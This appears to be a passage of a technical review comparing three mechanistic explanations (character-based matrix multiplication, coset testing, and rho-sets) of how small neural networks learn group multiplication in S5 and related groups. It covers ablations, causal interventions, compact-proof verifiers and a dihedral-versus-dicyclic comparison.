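The match is close, but it doesn't prove that the main network's neurons test for cosets. Chughtai and colleagues measured similar shares for ρ(xy), between 9% and 13% on average, in hidden-layer networks trained on all seven of their groups, including C₁₁₃, which has no useful subgroups. The figures probably reflect what a ReLU does to the sum of two numbers in general. That counts against treating them as evidence of a matrix multiplication. Chughtai and colleagues had suspected that such a multiplication produced the remainder as a by-product.

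### Why the ablations look the same

Stander and colleagues didn't repeat all the ablations, but they agreed that the network needs the weights that concentrate on irreps. Since those weights also concentrate on cosets, removing them would harm the network under either account.

This reply doesn't address the more striking result that the main network works just as well with only the ρ(xy) part of its hidden layer. The averages just calculated explain this result. Keeping only this part replaces each activation with its average over all input pairs that have the same product. In the five-vector circuit, the neuron for objects i and j then outputs 0 if xy sends j to i, and 2 otherwise. Adding up the output weights gives each candidate z a score equal to a constant plus twice the number of objects that z and xy send to the same place. This is the GCR score, up to scale and a constant.

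The ablation therefore turns a circuit that doesn't follow GCR into one with exactly the logits GCR predicts. It also improves the circuit. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the correct answer leads by 2 before the ablation. Afterwards it leads by 4, because the closest wrong answers differ from it in where they send two objects. Keeping only the character part of the logits has the same effect, which fits the 70% drop in loss that Chughtai and colleagues observed when they did this. The ablations show that the network relies on information about xy, but this is true under all three accounts.

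### Are irreps and cosets two names for one thing?

Stander and colleagues give several reasons why the first two accounts can't describe the same mechanism in different terms, as they might if every subgroup corresponded to one irrep. S₅ has 156 subgroups but only 7 irreps, and S₁₂ has more than 10 billion subgroups but only 77 irreps. For most subgroups of S₅, the function marking membership also has components in several irreps. For the subgroup generated by a single swap, it has components in every irrep except the sign.

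Comparing 156 with 7 overstates the mismatch, because conjugate subgroups correspond to different vectors within the same irrep. Apart from {e} and S₅ itself, the subgroups form only 17 conjugacy classes, which is still too many for a one-to-one match.

The output weights provide more direct evidence. Their average correlation is 0.81 between neurons that test for the same coset. It is −0.002 between neurons whose subgroups are conjugate but different, such as H₁ and H₂, which is about the same as between arbitrary neurons. Stander and colleagues conclude that the network treats cosets as units, but not irreps or conjugacy classes.

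The high correlation supports the coset account, since GCR does not require neurons to form such groups. The low correlation is weak evidence about irreps, because the matrix entries of the standard irrep span 16 dimensions, so many neurons can belong to this irrep and have uncorrelated output weights. In the five-vector circuit, all the neurons belong to the standard irrep, but the average correlation between the output weights of different pairs is −0.04.

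Stander and colleagues also point to D₁₀, a ten-element subgroup consisting of the symmetries of a pentagon. Its neurons concentrate on one of the two five-dimensional irreps of S₅ in some runs and on the second in others. They argue that GCR would count these as different circuits although they behave identically. But the neurons differ in what they distinguish, even though the subgroup is the same. D₁₀ is contained in F₂₀, and a function that is constant on the cosets of D₁₀ and belongs to the irrep associated with F₂₀ must also be constant on the larger cosets of F₂₀, so it can take at most six values. A function belonging to the other irrep has opposite values on the two halves of each F₂₀ coset, so it can take twelve.

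Wu and colleagues make the more general objection that cosets don't explain why each neuron uses a single irrep. The matrices that permute the cosets of a subgroup always contain the trivial irrep and, unless the subgroup is the whole group, at least one other. A function that is constant on cosets can mix all of these. For example, the subgroup S₃ × S₂ of S₅ has ten cosets, so the functions constant on them form a ten-dimensional space, with one dimension for the trivial irrep, four for the standard irrep and five for a five-dimensional one. Trained neurons use only the standard irrep or only the five-dimensional one, but the coset account allows any function in the space.

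Irreps alone don't explain the cosets either. The theorem in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* gives each neuron's weights the form bᵀρ(x)a for a single irrep ρ, but it doesn't restrict b enough to make the weights constant on cosets. For a typical b in the standard irrep of S₅, the weights can take 120 different values, one for each group element.

### When a function has both properties

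Wu and colleagues call a function f on the group a projected ρ-set if f(g) = aᵀρ(g)b for some vectors a and b, where b is unchanged by ρ(h) for at least one h other than e. They state as a theorem that f is both irrep-sparse and coset-concentrated exactly when it is a projected ρ-set.

If f(g) = aᵀρ(g)b, then f is irrep-sparse, because it is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g). It is also constant on the left cosets of the stabilizer of b, because every g in such a coset gives the same vector ρ(g)b.

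For the other direction, suppose that f is not zero everywhere, that f(g) = tr(ρ(g)A) for some matrix A, and that f is constant on the left cosets of H:

1. Averaging f over a coset gH doesn't change it.
2. The average of ρ(gh) over all h in H is ρ(g)P, where P is the average of the matrices ρ(h). Therefore f(g) = tr(ρ(g)PA).
3. The matrix P projects every vector onto the space of vectors that H leaves unchanged.
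4. If this space consists of the multiples of a single vector b, then PA = baᵀ for some vector a, and f(g) = tr(ρ(g)baᵀ) = aᵀρ(g)b.

The last step works only if H fixes just one direction. The published theorem omits this condition and fails without it. For example, a function on S₅ can be the sum of two numbers, one determined by where g sends object 3 and the other by where g sends object 4. If the five possible values of each number have mean zero, the function belongs to the standard irrep. It is also constant on the left cosets of the six-element subgroup that fixes 3 and 4. But unless the two lists of values are proportional, its coefficient matrix has rank two, so it can't have the form aᵀρ(g)b.

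This gap doesn't matter for the networks that Wu and colleagues describe, because they separately found that the neurons' matrices have rank one. The theorem holds for every subgroup under that condition. It also holds without it for F₂₀, A₅, S₃ × S₂ and the copies of S₄, each of which fixes at most one direction in any irrep.

Neither property is enough alone. The standard character is irrep-sparse, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it can't be constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element. The function that marks membership in H₁ is constant on cosets, but it combines the trivial and standard irreps, so it isn't irrep-sparse.

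The neuron with the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 has both properties. Functions that are constant on each of the five right cosets of H₁ form a five-dimensional space, with one dimension from the trivial irrep and four from the standard irrep. The trivial part of a function is its mean, which is zero for these values, so the left input belongs to the standard irrep alone and has the form b₁ᵀρ(x)a given in the third account.

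The coset account doesn't require the mean to be zero. Adding 1 to every left value and subtracting 1 from every right value wouldn't change the neuron's activation for any input, but both sets of weights would then mix two irreps. Weight decay probably prevents this in trained networks, since the weights are smallest when their mean is zero. That would explain why the trivial irrep is absent, but not why neurons for S₃ × S₂ also drop one of the two remaining irreps.

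### A matrix product with an extra factor

For a single neuron's input weights, then, the combined findings of the first two accounts come close to the third. What the third account adds is how the neurons fit together, and this makes it possible to say how much of GCR survives. Wu and colleagues rewrite the circuit's score using the inner product ⟨M, N⟩ of two matrices, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Since bᵀMb′ = ⟨M, bb′ᵀ⟩, the whole circuit becomes

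f(z | x, y) = ⟨ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹), Z⟩, with Z = −Σ_{b, b′} ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)] · bb′ᵀ

The matrix Z depends on the vector a and the ρ-set, but not on the inputs. In suitable coordinates the matrices of an irrep preserve lengths and angles, so one can move ρ(x⁻¹) and ρ(y⁻¹) to the other side of the inner product:

f(z | x, y) = ⟨ρ(z), ρ(x) Z ρ(y)⟩

GCR is the special case where Z is the identity matrix, which makes the score ⟨ρ(z), ρ(xy)⟩ = χ(xyz⁻¹). The ρ-set circuit inserts an extra factor between the two matrices.

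In the S₃ example, with one coordinate axis along a, Z is a 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 1 and ⅓, so it resembles the identity but gives one direction less weight. The cosine of the angle between Z and the identity, calculated with the same inner product, is 0.89. This equals the correlation between the penalties and the character, as it does for any Z, because the matrix entries of an irrep are orthogonal functions on the group. For the five-vector circuit in S₅ where neighbouring values of a are one unit apart, the diagonal entries are about 2.62, 0.72, 0.38 and 0.28. This Z is much further from the identity, so the character explains only 53% of the circuit's logits.

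The correct answer still scores highest, for much the same reason as in GCR. For any number t, let w(t) be the sum of the vectors b in the ρ-set for which aᵀb is at most t. All the vectors in the set add up to zero, because their sum is a vector that every ρ(g) leaves unchanged, and a non-trivial irrep has no such vector except zero. This makes it possible to rewrite Z as the integral of w(t)w(t)ᵀ over t. With g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, the score is then

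f(z | x, y) = ∫ w(t)ᵀ ρ(g) w(t) dt

Since ρ(g) doesn't change the length of w(t), the integrand is at most the squared length of w(t). It reaches this value for every t when ρ(g) is the identity matrix, as it is for z = xy. So no wrong answer can score higher than the correct one, and a wrong answer ties only if ρ(g) leaves w(t) unchanged for every t. This argument works for every ρ-set of a non-trivial real irrep, including the icosahedron of A₅, which the proof by Wu and colleagues doesn't cover.

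The circuit scores each candidate z by comparing ρ(z) with the matrix product ρ(x)Zρ(y), but no neuron computes an entry of that product. Each neuron takes the difference between one coordinate of ρ(x)a and one coordinate of ρ(y⁻¹)a and outputs it if it is positive. The product appears only in the logits, after the output weights have combined the neurons for all pairs.

A network that squares its neurons' inputs could come much closer to GCR. The square of bᵀρ(x)a + aᵀρ(y)b′ contains the term 2bᵀρ(x)aaᵀρ(y)b′. Summing this term over d perpendicular unit vectors a gives 2bᵀρ(xy)b′, because the matrices aaᵀ sum to the identity. Further neurons can cancel the other terms. Such a hidden layer would multiply the two matrices exactly, but it would need neurons with different vectors a, whereas all the neurons of a circuit share the same a in the ReLU networks that fit the third account.

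## Which tests can tell the accounts apart?

A test can separate the three accounts only if they predict different results. Researchers have tried altering trained networks, proving guarantees about their accuracy, and comparing two groups that many measurements can't distinguish.

### Altering a trained network

In a causal intervention, researchers change part of a trained network and check whether its behaviour changes as their explanation predicts. Stander and colleagues altered 128 S₅ networks in nine ways. Wu and colleagues later made the same changes to 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. The table shows the averages.

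| Change to the network | S₅ accuracy | S₅ loss | Modulo 53 accuracy | Modulo 53 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97×10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Flip the sign of both inputs | 100% | 1.97×10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Flip the sign of the left input | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Flip the sign of the right input | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
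| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69×10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add weak noise with mean 0 | 99.99% | 2.96×10⁻⁶ | 99.51% | 0.0752 |
| Add stronger noise with mean 0 | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.90% | 0.829 |
| Add stronger noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add stronger noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

Stander and colleagues designed each change to the network to test a property of the coset circuit. The left and right embeddings record different kinds of coset, so swapping them should ruin the network's performance. A neuron's two inputs cancel when the product lies in its coset, and flipping the sign of one input destroys this cancellation unless the other is flipped too. Because a sum of zero carries the signal, upward noise in the sums should do more harm than downward noise. A ReLU neuron misses about half of the products outside its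 coset, and replacing the ReLU with the absolute value would let it detect them all. The S₅ results matched all these predictions.

But the interventions have effects in the same directions for addition modulo 53 as for S₅. Since 53 is prime, this group has no useful subgroups, so networks trained on it can't use the coset circuit. The effects differ in size, partly because Wu and colleagues trained for fewer steps and started from a higher loss. They conclude that the interventions provide little positive evidence for cosets in S₅.

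The interventions gave the same results for two different mechanisms, even if the networks for addition rely on approximate cosets, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues. The neurons described there fire strongly when the answer lies in their approximate coset, whereas a neuron in the coset circuit does not fire when the answer lies in its coset.

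The embedding swap is the least informative of the changes. It feeds the vectors from each embedding table into the half of the linear layer that was trained with the other table. Any network with two separate tables should fail this test, even if it was trained on addition, where the order of the inputs doesn't matter. Swapping the merged functions w_l and w_r instead would make the network compute yx, which equals xy for 840 of the 14,400 pairs in S₅, or 5.8%.

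All three accounts can also explain the sign flips. In GCR, changing the sign of both matrices leaves their product unchanged. Changing one sign reverses every score, so the correct answer goes from first place to last. In the ρ-set circuit for the standard irrep, flipping one sign turns the difference in the penalty formula into a sum:

penalty(z) = ½ Σⱼ | a(x⁻¹z(j)) + a(y(j)) |

For the correct product, the two terms are equal for every j, so it receives the largest possible penalty. This explains why accuracy falls to 0%, below the 0.8% expected from guessing, and why the loss rises far above 4.79. In a network that adds angles, flipping one sign adds half a turn to one of the angles, which also reverses the scores.

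### Why the absolute value helps

Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss in S₅ by a factor of more than five million. Stander and colleagues call this "a very strange property" that GCR does not predict. Wu and colleagues explain it by splitting the ReLU into two halves:

ReLU(t) = ½t + ½|t|

In the ρ-set circuit, the linear half contributes nothing to the logits. Its contribution is

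−½ Σ_{b, b′} bᵀρ(z)b′ · [ bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′ ]

The first term in the brackets doesn't depend on b′, so it vanishes when one sums over b′, because the vectors in the set add up to zero. The second term vanishes in the same way when one sums over b. Only ½|t| affects the result, so replacing the ReLU with |t| doubles the circuit's logits. Flipping both signs therefore makes no difference, since |−t| = |t|.

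Doubling the logits makes a network that already answers correctly more confident. If the correct answer's logit exceeds those of its k closest competitors by M, the loss is roughly k·e⁻ᴹ when it is small. Doubling the logits changes this to k·e⁻²ᴹ, which is the square of the original loss, divided by k. The original loss was 1.97×10⁻⁶, and its square is 3.9×10⁻¹², so the measured loss of 3.69×10⁻¹³ after doubling corresponds to about ten close competitors. That is plausible given 119 wrong answers, although averaging over 128 networks makes the estimate rough.

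The sign circuit is a partial exception because its output bias doesn't double along with its neurons. The correct parity still scores higher after the change.

The linear halves also cancel in the networks for addition, where the output weights vary at twice the frequency of the inputs. Contrary to what Stander and colleagues suggest, they cancel in the multiplication formulas that Chughtai and colleagues proposed for GCR as well. With the absolute value, the formula for two signs becomes

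|s + t| + |−s − t| − |s − t| − |t − s| = 4st

This is twice the original result, and the formula for numbers that are −1, 0 or 1 doubles too, so the effect doesn't count against GCR. It shows that the linear parts of the neurons largely cancel, which is compatible with all three accounts.

The noise results depend mostly on the ReLU. An inactive neuron stays inactive when noise lowers its sum, but it can become active when noise raises it. Upward noise may therefore disrupt any network with many inactive neurons more than downward noise does.

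Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it. For example, if flipping both signs had ruined the S₅ networks' performance, that would have been strong evidence against all three accounts.

A different intervention could distinguish the coset account from the ρ-set account. It would give each neuron in a five-vector circuit its own five coset values, with the same values negated on the right. The coset account gives no general reason to expect worse performance, but under the ρ-set account the correct answer would no longer be guaranteed to score highest.

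### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by trying to use them to prove guarantees of the networks' accuracy. The idea is that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove such a guarantee with less work than trying every input. The method, called a compact proof, comes from earlier work by a group including Jason Gross, who also co-wrote Wu's paper.

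The proof comes from a program called a verifier. It takes the network's weights, the group and a description of the proposed explanation, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must be valid even if the explanation is false. Otherwise, someone could get a perfect bound by submitting the claim that the network is always right.

Two simple verifiers need no explanation of how the network works. One always returns 0%, which is valid but useless. The other returns the exact accuracy by trying every input, which takes the full amount of computation. A good explanation should let a verifier get close to the exact accuracy with less computation.

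The verifiers for cosets and ρ-sets follow the same four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network, whose weights have exactly the proposed form.
2. For each input pair, find a lower bound on the idealised network's margin, which is the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer.
3. For each input pair, find an upper bound on how much of this margin the differences between the idealised and the real network could remove.
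4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than this distance. Their share of all pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

For example, suppose the correct answer leads by 3 in the idealised network. If the real network's logit is at most 0.5 lower for the correct answer and at most 1 higher for any wrong answer, the real lead is at least 1.5, so the real network must answer correctly. We can establish this without computing all of its logits.

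### What the proofs cost

For a network with m neurons, computing all the logits for one input pair takes about m|G| operations. Doing this for all |G|² pairs takes about m|G|³, or 221 million for an S₅ network with 128 neurons. Wu and colleagues' verifiers need a number of operations proportional to m|G|², which is 1.8 million for the same network.

In the second step, the ρ-set verifier only has to run its idealised network on one input pair, because the network is bi-equivariant and the margin for one pair gives the margin for all of them. Before relying on this, the verifier checks that the proposed vectors form a ρ-set, that the neurons in each circuit have the same vector a, and that all pairs of vectors have equal weight.

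In the third step, comparing every logit of the two networks would again take on the order of m|G|³ operations. The verifier instead treats the hidden activations for an input pair as one long vector, and each answer's output weights as another. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The verifier uses this to bound the effect of all differences in the output weights at once, and it bounds the effect of differences in the activations in a similar way. It then adds the largest difference in the output bias. These bounds are quick to compute but loose, because they allow for errors in all the neurons reinforcing one another.

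The coset verifier has to make further pessimistic assumptions. It builds its idealised network by averaging each neuron's left and right weights over the proposed cosets. It also gives each neuron the same output weight for all elements outside its coset, and lowers any weight inside the coset that exceeds this value. The coset account does not specify the neurons' coset values, so the verifier uses the smallest total activation that the neurons for a coset produce for any product outside that coset.

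### Results for S₅, S₄ and A₅

Wu and colleagues applied the verifiers to 100 networks trained on S₅. They found by inspection that 45 depart from the ρ-set account because *a* varies between neurons or some pairs of vectors are missing. The other 55 showed neither problem.

| | Cosets | ρ-sets | Trying every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean guaranteed accuracy, all 100 networks | 0% | 50.4% | 100% |
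| Mean guaranteed accuracy, the 55 networks that fit the ρ-set account | 0% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Mean computing time | not reported | 0.75 s | 2.20 s |

The coset verifier gave no guarantee for any network. Its idealised networks had positive margins, but the bound on their distance from the real networks exceeded those margins. An output bias would have increased this distance, but even the networks without one received no guarantee.

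With ρ-sets, most networks received a guarantee close to either 100% or 0%. The 55 of the 100 networks that fit the account averaged 91.7%, which yields essentially the whole overall mean of 50.4% (0.55 × 91.7% ≈ 50.4%), so the 45 that depart from the account received almost nothing. The guarantee was at least 95% in 45 networks, which must therefore be among the 55 that fit. The other ten that fit have weaker guarantees, averaging between about 54% and 77%.

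The 91.7% figure measures how closely the networks that remain after the exclusions match the formula, not how often the account is right. Wu and colleagues discovered many of the departures by examining networks with poor bounds, and the verifier requires a shared *a* and equal weights for all pairs. It is therefore unsurprising that the excluded networks received bounds near zero.

The verifier also saves less time than the estimates suggest. Those estimates, m|G|² and m|G|³, differ by a factor of 120 for S₅, but they ignore constant factors, and the verifier was about three times as fast as trying every input. The 0.75 seconds also exclude the time needed to find the explanation. Wu and colleagues ran their automated search for ρ-sets repeatedly and kept the explanation with the highest bound. This is legitimate because every bound is valid, but the searches take time, so the whole procedure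 isn't necessarily faster than trying every input.

The guarantees cover only accuracy. Wu and colleagues also tried two methods of bounding the loss, which reflects how confident the network is, but neither produced a meaningful bound.

They repeated the analysis with 100 networks for each of S₄ and A₅. The account again gave useful guarantees for some networks, but it fitted fewer of them.

| Group | Elements | Networks that depart from the ρ-set account |
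|---|---|---|
| S₅ | 120 | 45% |
| S₄ | 24 | 48% |
| A₅ | 60 | 78% |

### What a failed proof means

A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation because it proves that a particular network's weights are close enough to the proposed formula for the formula to explain the network's correct answers. The ρ-set account has passed this test for 45 of the S₅ networks, and neither earlier account has passed it.

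A bound of 0% is much weaker evidence against an explanation. The explanation may be wrong, but it may also be correct but incomplete, or the verifier's estimates may be too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some assumptions in their coset verifier may have been stronger than necessary. Turning an informal explanation into a verifier requires judgement, and here critics of the coset account made those judgements. A verifier designed by its supporters might have given a higher bound.

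Every network showed coset concentration, so the coset result also doesn't cast doubt on that property. It suggests that coset concentration alone doesn't determine enough of the weights to guarantee correct answers.

Wu and colleagues report no separate bound for GCR. They say only that they couldn't obtain useful bounds from the earlier explanations alone. GCR specifies the logits but not how the ReLU layer should produce them, so it provides no idealised weights. Even a verifier that worked directly with the logits would have trouble, because in some S₅ networks the characters leave much of the logits' variance unexplained.

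### Two groups with the same character table

In *Irreducible representations versus cosets*, Brook Stefanou (2026) compared networks trained on two groups with 104 elements each: the dihedral group of rotations and reflections of a regular 52-sided polygon, and a dicyclic group. Both contain 52 rotations, which are the powers of an element r, and 52 other elements s for which srs⁻¹ = r⁻¹. In the dihedral group each s is a reflection, so s² is the identity, whereas in the dicyclic group s² is the half-turn r²⁶.

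The two groups have the same character table, with four one-dimensional and 25 two-dimensional irreps, so a measurement that uses only characters can't distinguish them. But the dihedral group has 53 subgroups with two elements, and the dicyclic group has only one. All the irreps of the dihedral group are real, whereas 13 of the two-dimensional irreps of the dicyclic group are quaternionic, so no choice of coordinates makes all their 2×2 matrices real.

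Stefanou argued that if networks use cosets, the difference in the groups' subgroups should show up in the trained networks, and if they multiply matrices, the difference between real and quaternionic irreps should. Stefanou made the comparison because the published evidence for both accounts supposedly depended on characters alone. This overstates the problem, since Chughtai and colleagues had recovered whole matrices from the hidden layer and Stander and colleagues had found cosets in the weights of single neurons. The comparison also leaves out the ρ-set account, which Wu and colleagues had already published.

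Before comparing the groups in this project, Stefanou's first in mechanistic interpretability, Stefanou tested the methods on artificial data with a known answer and on addition modulo 113. For addition modulo 113, three frequencies contained 94% of the embedding's variance. Removing any one of them raised the loss by at least 9, while removing any other frequency raised it by less than 0.05.

The main experiments used one-layer transformers with 256 hidden neurons. Stefanou first trained 38 networks per group, each from a different random starting point, and later increased this to 138. Stefanou compared the finished networks only for starting points from which the networks for both groups had generalised, which left 27 starting points at first and 105 later.

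| Measurement | Dihedral | Dicyclic |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that generalised | 129 of 138 | 112 of 138 |
| Mean number of steps until they did | about 22,000 | about 40,000 |
| Coset information beyond the irreps, 27 starting points | −0.055 | −0.044 |
| Matrix-versus-trace gap, 27 starting points | 0.074 | 0.055 |
| Matrix-versus-trace gap, 105 starting points | 0.063 | 0.038 |

### Speed of learning

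The clearest difference was that networks trained on the dicyclic group took almost twice as long to generalise as those trained on the dihedral group. Of the 26 dicyclic networks that failed, 17 never got beyond memorising the training pairs, whereas all nine dihedral networks that failed came close to full accuracy. With half the weight decay, only the dihedral networks generalised. Stefanou found that networks with a single hidden layer were also slower on the dicyclic group, taking almost three times as long.

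The first two accounts describe the finished network and not how training reaches it, so neither predicts this difference, and it doesn't favour either of them. In the larger set of runs, the dicyclic networks developed their quaternionic irreps last, typically about 10,000 steps after the real ones. This suggests the quaternionic irreps caused the delay, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

The ρ-set account offers a possible reason that Stefanou did not examine. In a faithful irrep of the dihedral group, each corner of the polygon is left in place by some reflection, so the 52 corners form a ρ-set. In a faithful quaternionic irrep, only the identity leaves any non-zero vector unchanged, so the smallest ρ-set has 104 vectors. Larger sets require more neurons, and a complete circuit would need 2,704 even for 52 vectors, so these networks would have to omit most pairs of vectors or combine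 smaller irreps that aren't faithful. In preliminary runs, networks four times as wide learned the dicyclic group about as fast as the dihedral one. That would fit a shortage of capacity, but Stefanou ran only four such networks per group.

### Decoding the coset of the product

Stefanou next tested whether the networks contain information about cosets that their irreps don't explain. For each of the seven normal subgroups other than {e} and the whole group, Stefanou used a linear classifier to predict the coset of xy from the network's internal activations. The classifier often reached 100% accuracy. Stefanou then subtracted the accuracy achievable with only the irreps on which the network concentrates. On average, the difference was slightly below zero for both groups. It was also close to zero in the networks with a single hidden layer, and Stefanou concluded that the coset account gains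 no support beyond what the irreps already provide.

This is weak evidence against the coset account for two reasons. First, the coset circuit relies mainly on subgroups that aren't normal, such as H₁ and H₅ in S₅. Their natural counterparts in the dihedral group are the 52 subgroups that consist of the identity and one reflection. None of these is normal, so the test excluded them all.

Second, the coset account doesn't predict coset information outside the irreps. Stander and colleagues argue that the neurons concentrate on irreps because they concentrate on cosets. If the irreps a network uses are enough to identify the coset, the difference will be zero or less whether the neurons test for cosets or multiply matrices.

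Studies of networks trained on dihedral groups have found coset structure in their neurons. In *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, McCracken, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that pre-activations concentrate on exact and approximate cosets. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* (2026) reports coset structure in the neurons of both transformers and multilayer perceptrons, a class that includes the hidden-layer networks in the dispute. It proposes that different sets of these neurons solve smaller parts of the problem and that the logits combine the results. These findings support the coset account's description of single neurons, but they don't rule out the irreps, because a neuron can have both coset and irrep structure.

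### The matrix-versus-trace gap

For the last comparison, Stefanou tried to predict the logits from the matrices ρ(xyz⁻¹) of the irreps a network uses, first from all their entries and then from their traces alone. The gap is the extra share of the logits' variance that the full matrices explain compared with the traces. Stefanou expected this gap to differ between real and quaternionic irreps if the networks multiply matrices.

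With 27 starting points, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.25), and Stefanou called this "a real null, not an underpowered one". That conclusion was premature, because with 105 starting points a difference of similar size was significant (p = 0.0019), and it also appeared in the networks with a single hidden layer. Given how much the gap varied between networks, a test with 27 starting points would have detected a difference of this size only about a third of the time. The difference was also in the opposite direction from the one Stefanou had expected.

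The gap can't decide between GCR and the ρ-set account, however, because both predict that it is zero. In GCR the scores are characters of xyz⁻¹, so the full matrices can't add anything to the traces. The scores of a ρ-set circuit depend on x⁻¹zy⁻¹ instead. This element is conjugate to the inverse of xyz⁻¹:

x(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)x⁻¹ = zy⁻¹x⁻¹ = (xyz⁻¹)⁻¹

As x varies with xyz⁻¹ fixed, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ runs through a whole conjugacy class. A prediction based only on xyz⁻¹ can therefore capture at most the average score over that class, which for a single irrep is a multiple of the character. The matrices would again predict the logits no better than the traces, even though the circuit's scores differ within a conjugacy class. Detecting those differences would require predicting the logits from the entries of ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹). The gaps Stefanou measured, which averaged between 1% and 7% of the variance, must come from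 something in the trained networks that both idealised algorithms leave out.

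## Do different networks learn the same solution?

Most of the detailed evidence for the three accounts comes from networks trained on S₅, and much of the evidence for GCR comes from a single network. Chughtai and colleagues chose group multiplication to find out whether such results carry over to other networks, so they repeated their analysis on seven groups: the cyclic groups C₁₁₃ and C₁₁₈, the dihedral groups D₅₉ and D₆₁, S₅, S₆ and A₅. They used four networks of each architecture per group, and also analysed 50 hidden-layer networks trained on S₅.

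"A Toy Model of Universality" concluded that universality holds in its weak form but not its strong form. All the networks appeared to use GCR, but networks trained on the same group used different irreps.

### The same kind of features in seven groups

For each network, Chughtai and colleagues identified the key irreps, those whose characters had a correlation above 0.005 with the logits. They then measured how much of the variance in the network's input and output weights these irreps explain. The table gives averages over four networks.

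| Group | Hidden-layer network: left embedding | Hidden-layer network: unembedding | Transformer: embedding | Transformer: output weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁₁₃ | 99.5% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 99.5% |
| C₁₁₈ | 99.8% | 98.4% | 94.1% | 99.6% |
| D₅₉ | 99.7% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| D₆₁ | 99.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.4% |
| S₅ | 100.0% | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| S₆ | 99.7% | 93.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
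| A₅ | 99.0% | 93.3% | 97.5% | 97.4% |

These figures are more surprising when a network has fewer key irreps. In C₁₁₃, five frequencies would explain only about 9% of a random embedding, so 99.5% is striking. An S₅ network that used every irrep except the trivial and six-dimensional ones would reach 69% by chance.

The ablation results were less uniform. Removing the ρ(xy) part of the hidden layer raised the loss above that of random guessing for every group and both architectures. Keeping only that part lowered the loss in the hidden-layer networks for all five non-abelian groups. In the cyclic groups it raised the loss, from 0.000016 to 0.0069 in the hidden-layer networks for C₁₁₃ and from less than 0.000001 to 0.255 in the transformers for C₁₁₈. Each figure is an average over four networks, so one poor network could account for much of it. Still, the claim that the rest of the hidden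 layer is unnecessary has weaker support in the cyclic groups, where researchers first found the algorithm.

These results fit all three accounts, so the study is strong evidence that the networks' features come from a common family, but not that all the networks multiply matrices.

### Which irreps, how many and in what order

The 50 S₅ networks did not all use the same irreps, even though they had the same architecture and training data. This contradicts strong universality. The networks learned the sign and standard irreps most often. They learned the two five-dimensional irreps and the sign-twisted standard irrep (the standard irrep multiplied by the sign) less often, at about equal rates. No network learned the six-dimensional irrep.

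The number of key irreps varied too. Two was the most common, typically the sign and standard irreps, but some networks had more. Transformers consistently learned fewer irreps than hidden-layer networks, although they had more parameters and four times as many hidden neurons. This surprised Chughtai and colleagues, who took it as further evidence against strong universality.

The order in which networks learned the irreps was only partly predictable. They consistently learned the sign irrep first, even small networks that never generalized. Some small networks that did generalize discarded it later, apparently to make room for a larger irrep. The other irreps didn't appear strictly in order of dimension. In one S₅ network, the test loss first fell when the network had learned the standard irrep, levelled off while it learned a five-dimensional irrep around step 100,000, and then fell again.

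Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to prefer simple irreps, using dimension as a rough measure of simplicity. The smallest faithful irreps of S₅ are the standard irrep and its sign-twisted version, both four-dimensional, so they expected networks to choose arbitrarily between these two, or use both, and to ignore larger ones. Instead, networks often learned five-dimensional irreps and clearly preferred the standard irrep to the twisted one.

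### Why networks prefer one four-dimensional irrep to the other

GCR makes the preference for the standard irrep hard to explain. Both irreps have 4×4 matrices, so looking up and multiplying the matrices should be equally difficult for each. The twisted irrep should even work better. With the standard character, the correct answer scores 4 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 2. The twisted character multiplies these scores by the sign, which changes the 2 to −2 and leaves 1 as the highest wrong score. The correct answer still scores 4, so its lead grows from 2 to 3. Chughtai and colleagues also noted that the twisted irrep performs better for weights of a given size.

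Wu and colleagues propose that what matters is the size of the irrep's smallest ρ-set. The standard irrep permutes five vectors, one for each object. The permutations that leave object 5 in place also leave its vector unchanged. In the twisted irrep, the odd permutations of this kind reverse that vector, because the sign multiplies it by −1, so the smallest ρ-set must contain the five vectors and their negatives, ten in all. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors, so it needs 25 neurons for the standard irrep and 100 for the twisted one.

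The same calculation is possible for every irrep of S₅, since a ρ-set has one vector for each coset of its stabilizer.

| Irrep | Dimension | Stabilizer | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons for all pairs | How often the 50 networks learned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | S₅ | 1 | 1 | not counted |
| Sign | 1 | A₅ | 2 | 4 | most often |
| Standard | 4 | S₄ | 5 | 25 | most often |
| First five-dimensional | 5 | F₂₀ | 6 | 36 | less often |
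| Sign-twisted standard | 4 | A₄ | 10 | 100 | less often |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | S₃ × S₂ | 10 | 100 | less often |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | C₆ or S₃ | 20 | 400 | never |

(The summary table in the paper gives 12 for the second five-dimensional irrep. But S₃ × S₂ has 12 elements and therefore ten cosets, as a more detailed table in the same paper confirms.)

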